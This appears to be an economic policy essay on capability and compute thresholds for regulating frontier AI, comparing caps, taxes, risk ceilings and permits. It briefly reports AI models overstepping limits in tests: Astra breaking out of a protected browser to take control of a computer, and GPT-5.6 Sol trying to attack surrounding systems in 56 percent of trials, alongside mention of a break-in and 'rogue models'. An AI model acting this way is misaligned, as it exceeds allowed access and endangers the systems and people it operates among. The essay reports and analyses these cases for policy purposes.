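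OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for computer attacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified what it would do at Critical, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

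OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further measures, which were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer. Monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 percent.

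By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was past the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on an existing test of writing exploits. Because Astra might already have seen the flaws in that test during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown ones while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. Two days later OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable the company had broadly deployed.

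Adopting safeguards without being sure that a model has passed a dangerous capability level makes sense when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of the safeguards. If they cost $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm from a model past the level, they are worth adopting once the chance that the model is past it exceeds 2 percent. This holds whether harm jumps at the level or has been rising all along.

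To justify releasing Astra, OpenAI must believe that its safeguards remove most of the harm added at Critical. If it thought that harm jumps there whatever safeguards it uses, it would have had to stop. The evidence that the safeguards work this well is encouraging but incomplete. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues thought that attackers' access would have to fall to about 1.5 percent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and restricts Astra's most advanced abilities to approved users.

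The Hugging Face break-in happened earlier, in July, when OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, only High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. In a test OpenAI later modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A model's behaviour can therefore matter more than its capability, and a level defined only by capability does not account for this.

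### Jumps or points on a slope

A company can have good reason to add safeguards at a particular capability level even if harm does not jump there. Suppose expected harm rises by $1 billion a year with each unit of capability, and a set of safeguards removes nine-tenths of it for $4.5 billion a year. The safeguards are worth having from level 5, and a company that goes to level 6 without them costs society a net $0.9 billion a year. If harm instead jumped from zero to $100 billion a year at level 5, the same mistake would cost $85.5 billion a year.

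The exact position of a threshold matters far more if harm jumps there than if it rises smoothly. Anthropic's account of its own thresholds fits a smooth rise better. It wrote in March 2025 that they "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and by February 2026 it had found them far more ambiguous than expected. But ambiguous test results are only weak evidence about harm, because if a model already gets top marks on the available tests, its scores would not show a steep rise in danger.

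There is a stronger case that OpenAI's Critical level marks a real change, because at that level an attack that nobody could carry out before becomes possible. But in earlier tests on the simulated company network, models completed more and more steps for months before any completed the whole attack. Most company levels seem to be convenient points along a continuous rise in expected harm, which is steep in places.

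### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's old policy tied each capability level to specific safeguards. It also included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. It also began publishing reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

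Anthropic gave several reasons. Test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for action by other companies and governments, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for the highest levels were also more than any single company could achieve alone. A RAND study had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

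This last reason is a claim about the damage curve that one company faces. If a rival already has a model at level 10, a company that moves from 8 to 10 does not raise frontier capability, so its marginal damage stays close to zero until it passes level 10. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay fit this curve. If one of its models crosses the research threshold and competitors clearly won't have a similar one soon, Anthropic will hold back until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

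A second model at level 10 still adds some harm, because attackers can steal or misuse it and because a close competitor gives the leading company a reason to hurry. Every company can also argue that its own model adds little to the risk from its rivals' models, and these small additions build up. Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk as well, and requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

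### Legal compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and monitoring incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. Neither rule prohibited training a model above its threshold.

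Such a threshold works like a fixed charge for crossing it, equal to the cost of the duties. Suppose the duties cost $20 million and each doubling of training compute adds one unit of capability. If c is 1, a developer that stops x units below its preferred level loses x²/2 billion dollars, so avoiding the duties saves money only if x is less than 0.2. Only developers that planned to exceed the threshold by less than about 15 percent in training compute would therefore stay below it.

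Regulators can impose a duty of this kind without believing that harm jumps at 10^25 operations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter, because regulators can measure it easily and predict it early. They would base decisions about safeguards mainly on capability tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

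A filter, which selects models for testing, can be useful at a level where a cap would be wasteful. Suppose danger starts at capability level 8, and predictions of capability from compute have an error with a standard deviation of 2. A model predicted to reach level 5 then has about a 7 percent chance of reaching 8 or more. Because testing is cheap, that chance is enough to justify it. A cap at the same point would also block the roughly 93 percent of such models that are harmless.

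Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) argues that compute thresholds will soon stop working even as a filter. Developers already want to use less compute because they pay for it, and a legal threshold gives them another reason. If regulators raise the threshold to follow the frontier, smaller companies will soon reach the same capability below it, but if they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

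Both problems are large at the rates reported in the literature. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, they cut it tenfold in the 30 months after the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. A model just under the line in December 2026 could therefore match one that needed almost 10^26 operations in 2024. Training compute for notable models was also growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest runs would have grown at least 30-fold over the same period, leaving the line far below them.

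The models a filter misses matter more than the extra ones it catches, because unnecessary tests cost little. The EU rule misses fewer models because it counts the compute developers use for fine-tuning and for generating training data, which covers some gains made after the main training run. It can't count the extra compute people use for each answer after release. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a fixed threshold than to one that regulators update and combine with capability tests.

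### A cap for sudden harm and a tax for gradual harm

The proposal by felipecalerof uses the slope argument most directly. It would cap the computing power each company can use for research in a year, and tax use just below the cap at a rising rate. Final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, so the cap would mostly restrict experiments. A separate cap on single training runs would stop companies from putting their whole allowance into one model. A company could earn a higher research cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely. A second tax, on AI use, would slow job losses and be higher for more capable systems.

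The hard cap assumes that harm from misuse and loss of control jumps, while the taxes assume that social harms rise smoothly. felipecalerof offers no data on either slope and argues that the harm is all-or-nothing, since AI either causes a catastrophe or doesn't. But expected harm from an all-or-nothing event can rise smoothly, just as a bridge's chance of collapse can rise smoothly with the weight on it. The forecasts about biological attacks show such a gradual rise. The better argument for a cap is that a catastrophe would do so much harm that even slight curvature in its probability makes marginal damage rise steeply.

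If harm jumps at a threshold, the cap also limits the wrong quantity, because restricting research compute slows capability growth without setting a maximum. If capability is at 5, the threshold is at 8, and the cap halves progress from two units a year to one, AI crosses the threshold in three years instead of one and a half. felipecalerof answers that slower growth gives tests time to detect dangerous abilities as they emerge. The cap therefore relies on warning signs, which a cap on capability at a known threshold would not need.

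felipecalerof is candid about other weaknesses. While the cap holds, chips and published methods keep improving, so more developers become able to pass the limit and each would gain more by doing so. A cap on each company binds only the leaders and lets followers catch up. Companies might also split into several firms or label research as something else.

The tax on use has better support, because job losses depend on how widely employers use AI. It still assumes that more capable systems replace workers instead of helping them. felipecalerof would switch to a flat rate if replacement followed total use, and drop the tax if no replacement appeared. Businesses will run models that anyone can download once the tax makes other services too expensive, which limits how high the tax can go.

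### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes several ways to slow AI development, starting with a temporary pause. The government could require companies to devote, for instance, 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research. It could instead let companies use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Once the government can run such a rule competently, the group would prefer a limit on the existential risk from each company, for example 1 percent a month, as estimated by independent assessors.

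The 1 percent comes from an illustrative calculation that starts with the same 18-month takeoff period and 75 percent risk of takeover that Gan used. The group guesses that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40 percent risk comes to about 0.94 percent a month for each company. But slower development gives the risk more time to accumulate, as it does under Gan's ceiling.

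| Length of the period | Total risk at 1% a month for each of three companies | Monthly ceiling per company for a total of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 48 months | 76% | 0.35% |

The group would allow more than the average in the most dangerous months and less in the early ones, but this still requires a limit on the total.

With a ceiling on risk, the regulator doesn't need to know where on the capability scale the danger lies. The slope comparison also changes, because expected harm rises in proportion to risk. If a takeover would cost $10,000 billion, each percentage point of risk adds $100 billion of expected harm, whether it is the first or the fifth. Since marginal damage is constant, Weitzman's test favours charging companies for risk over capping it. But each company at the ceiling would owe about $100 billion a month. Hardly any company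 could pay that for long, so the ceiling makes sense mainly because the government could enforce it by stopping the work.

The proposal's weakest point is measurement. Koessler and colleagues judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide such questions alone, but would use them to help set capability thresholds. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press assessors for low numbers and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The proposed limit is also extremely loose by the standards of other industries. One percent a month is about 11 percent a year, more than a thousand times the highest yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant that British regulators tolerate for a member of the public. The group based its figure on how far the United States could reduce risk without losing its lead, not on how much risk is acceptable.

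The group objects to fixed shares of computing power because these shares add most of the extra time while capability is low, and the group expects the danger to come late. The group is therefore assuming that marginal damage rises with capability. Gan's curve has that shape, but it relies on the group's own figures, so it is not independent evidence.

The nine-month rule depends less on estimates of the slope. If models improve by one unit in nine months, companies have to do research with systems one unit behind their best. If progress speeds up to five units in nine months, those systems are five units behind. The rule becomes stricter as progress accelerates and imposes little burden if progress never accelerates, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it.

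### Tradable permits for computing power

Joel Christoph's February 2026 proposal for the World Economic Forum would cap the total computing power for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for it. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and some of the money from selling permits could pay for testing in poorer countries.

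A fixed cap on total computing power makes sense if marginal damage rises steeply as that total grows. Christoph gives no evidence that it does. He notes that emissions under Europe's carbon market have fallen by roughly 47 percent, but this shows only that a government can run such a market. Carbon is also the standard case of flat marginal damage, where the slope comparison favours a tax.

The most serious objection is that frontier capability depends on the largest training run, not on total computing power. A hundred permits could cover ten runs of 10 units of computing power each or one run of 100, which would be 3.3 doublings larger than each of the ten. If customers mostly want the best model, the leading developer will pay the most for permits, and trading could raise frontier capability while the total stays fixed. felipecalerof rejects tradable permits for the related reason that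 the harm from a computing operation, unlike the harm from a tonne of carbon, depends on whether it is used in frontier research or in a startup.

Christoph accepts that "Compute is not harm", and his risk weights could address part of the problem. If very large runs needed three permits per unit of computing power, a hundred permits would cover a run of only 33 units. But to set those weights, the regulator would have to know how fast danger rises with the size of a run, which a simple total was supposed to make unnecessary.

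### Limits on how fast AI improves

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

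That condition assumes that harm rises steeply at the point where monitoring fails. This is plausible, since mistakes that people would have caught could then spread. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity improves fairly smoothly with computing power, so it would give regulators a steady scale, but it could miss gains from training a model to reason. The proposal also doesn't set a first limit, name a body to check compliance or specify a penalty.

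In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Supporters of this power don't have to assume any particular steepness in how harm rises, because officials could use it after seeing more evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports a limit that changes with what regulators learn, provided they learn it before the harm occurs. Timing is a difficulty because most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, when a 40-hour time horizon would have grown to about 1,300 hours at METR's latest pace.
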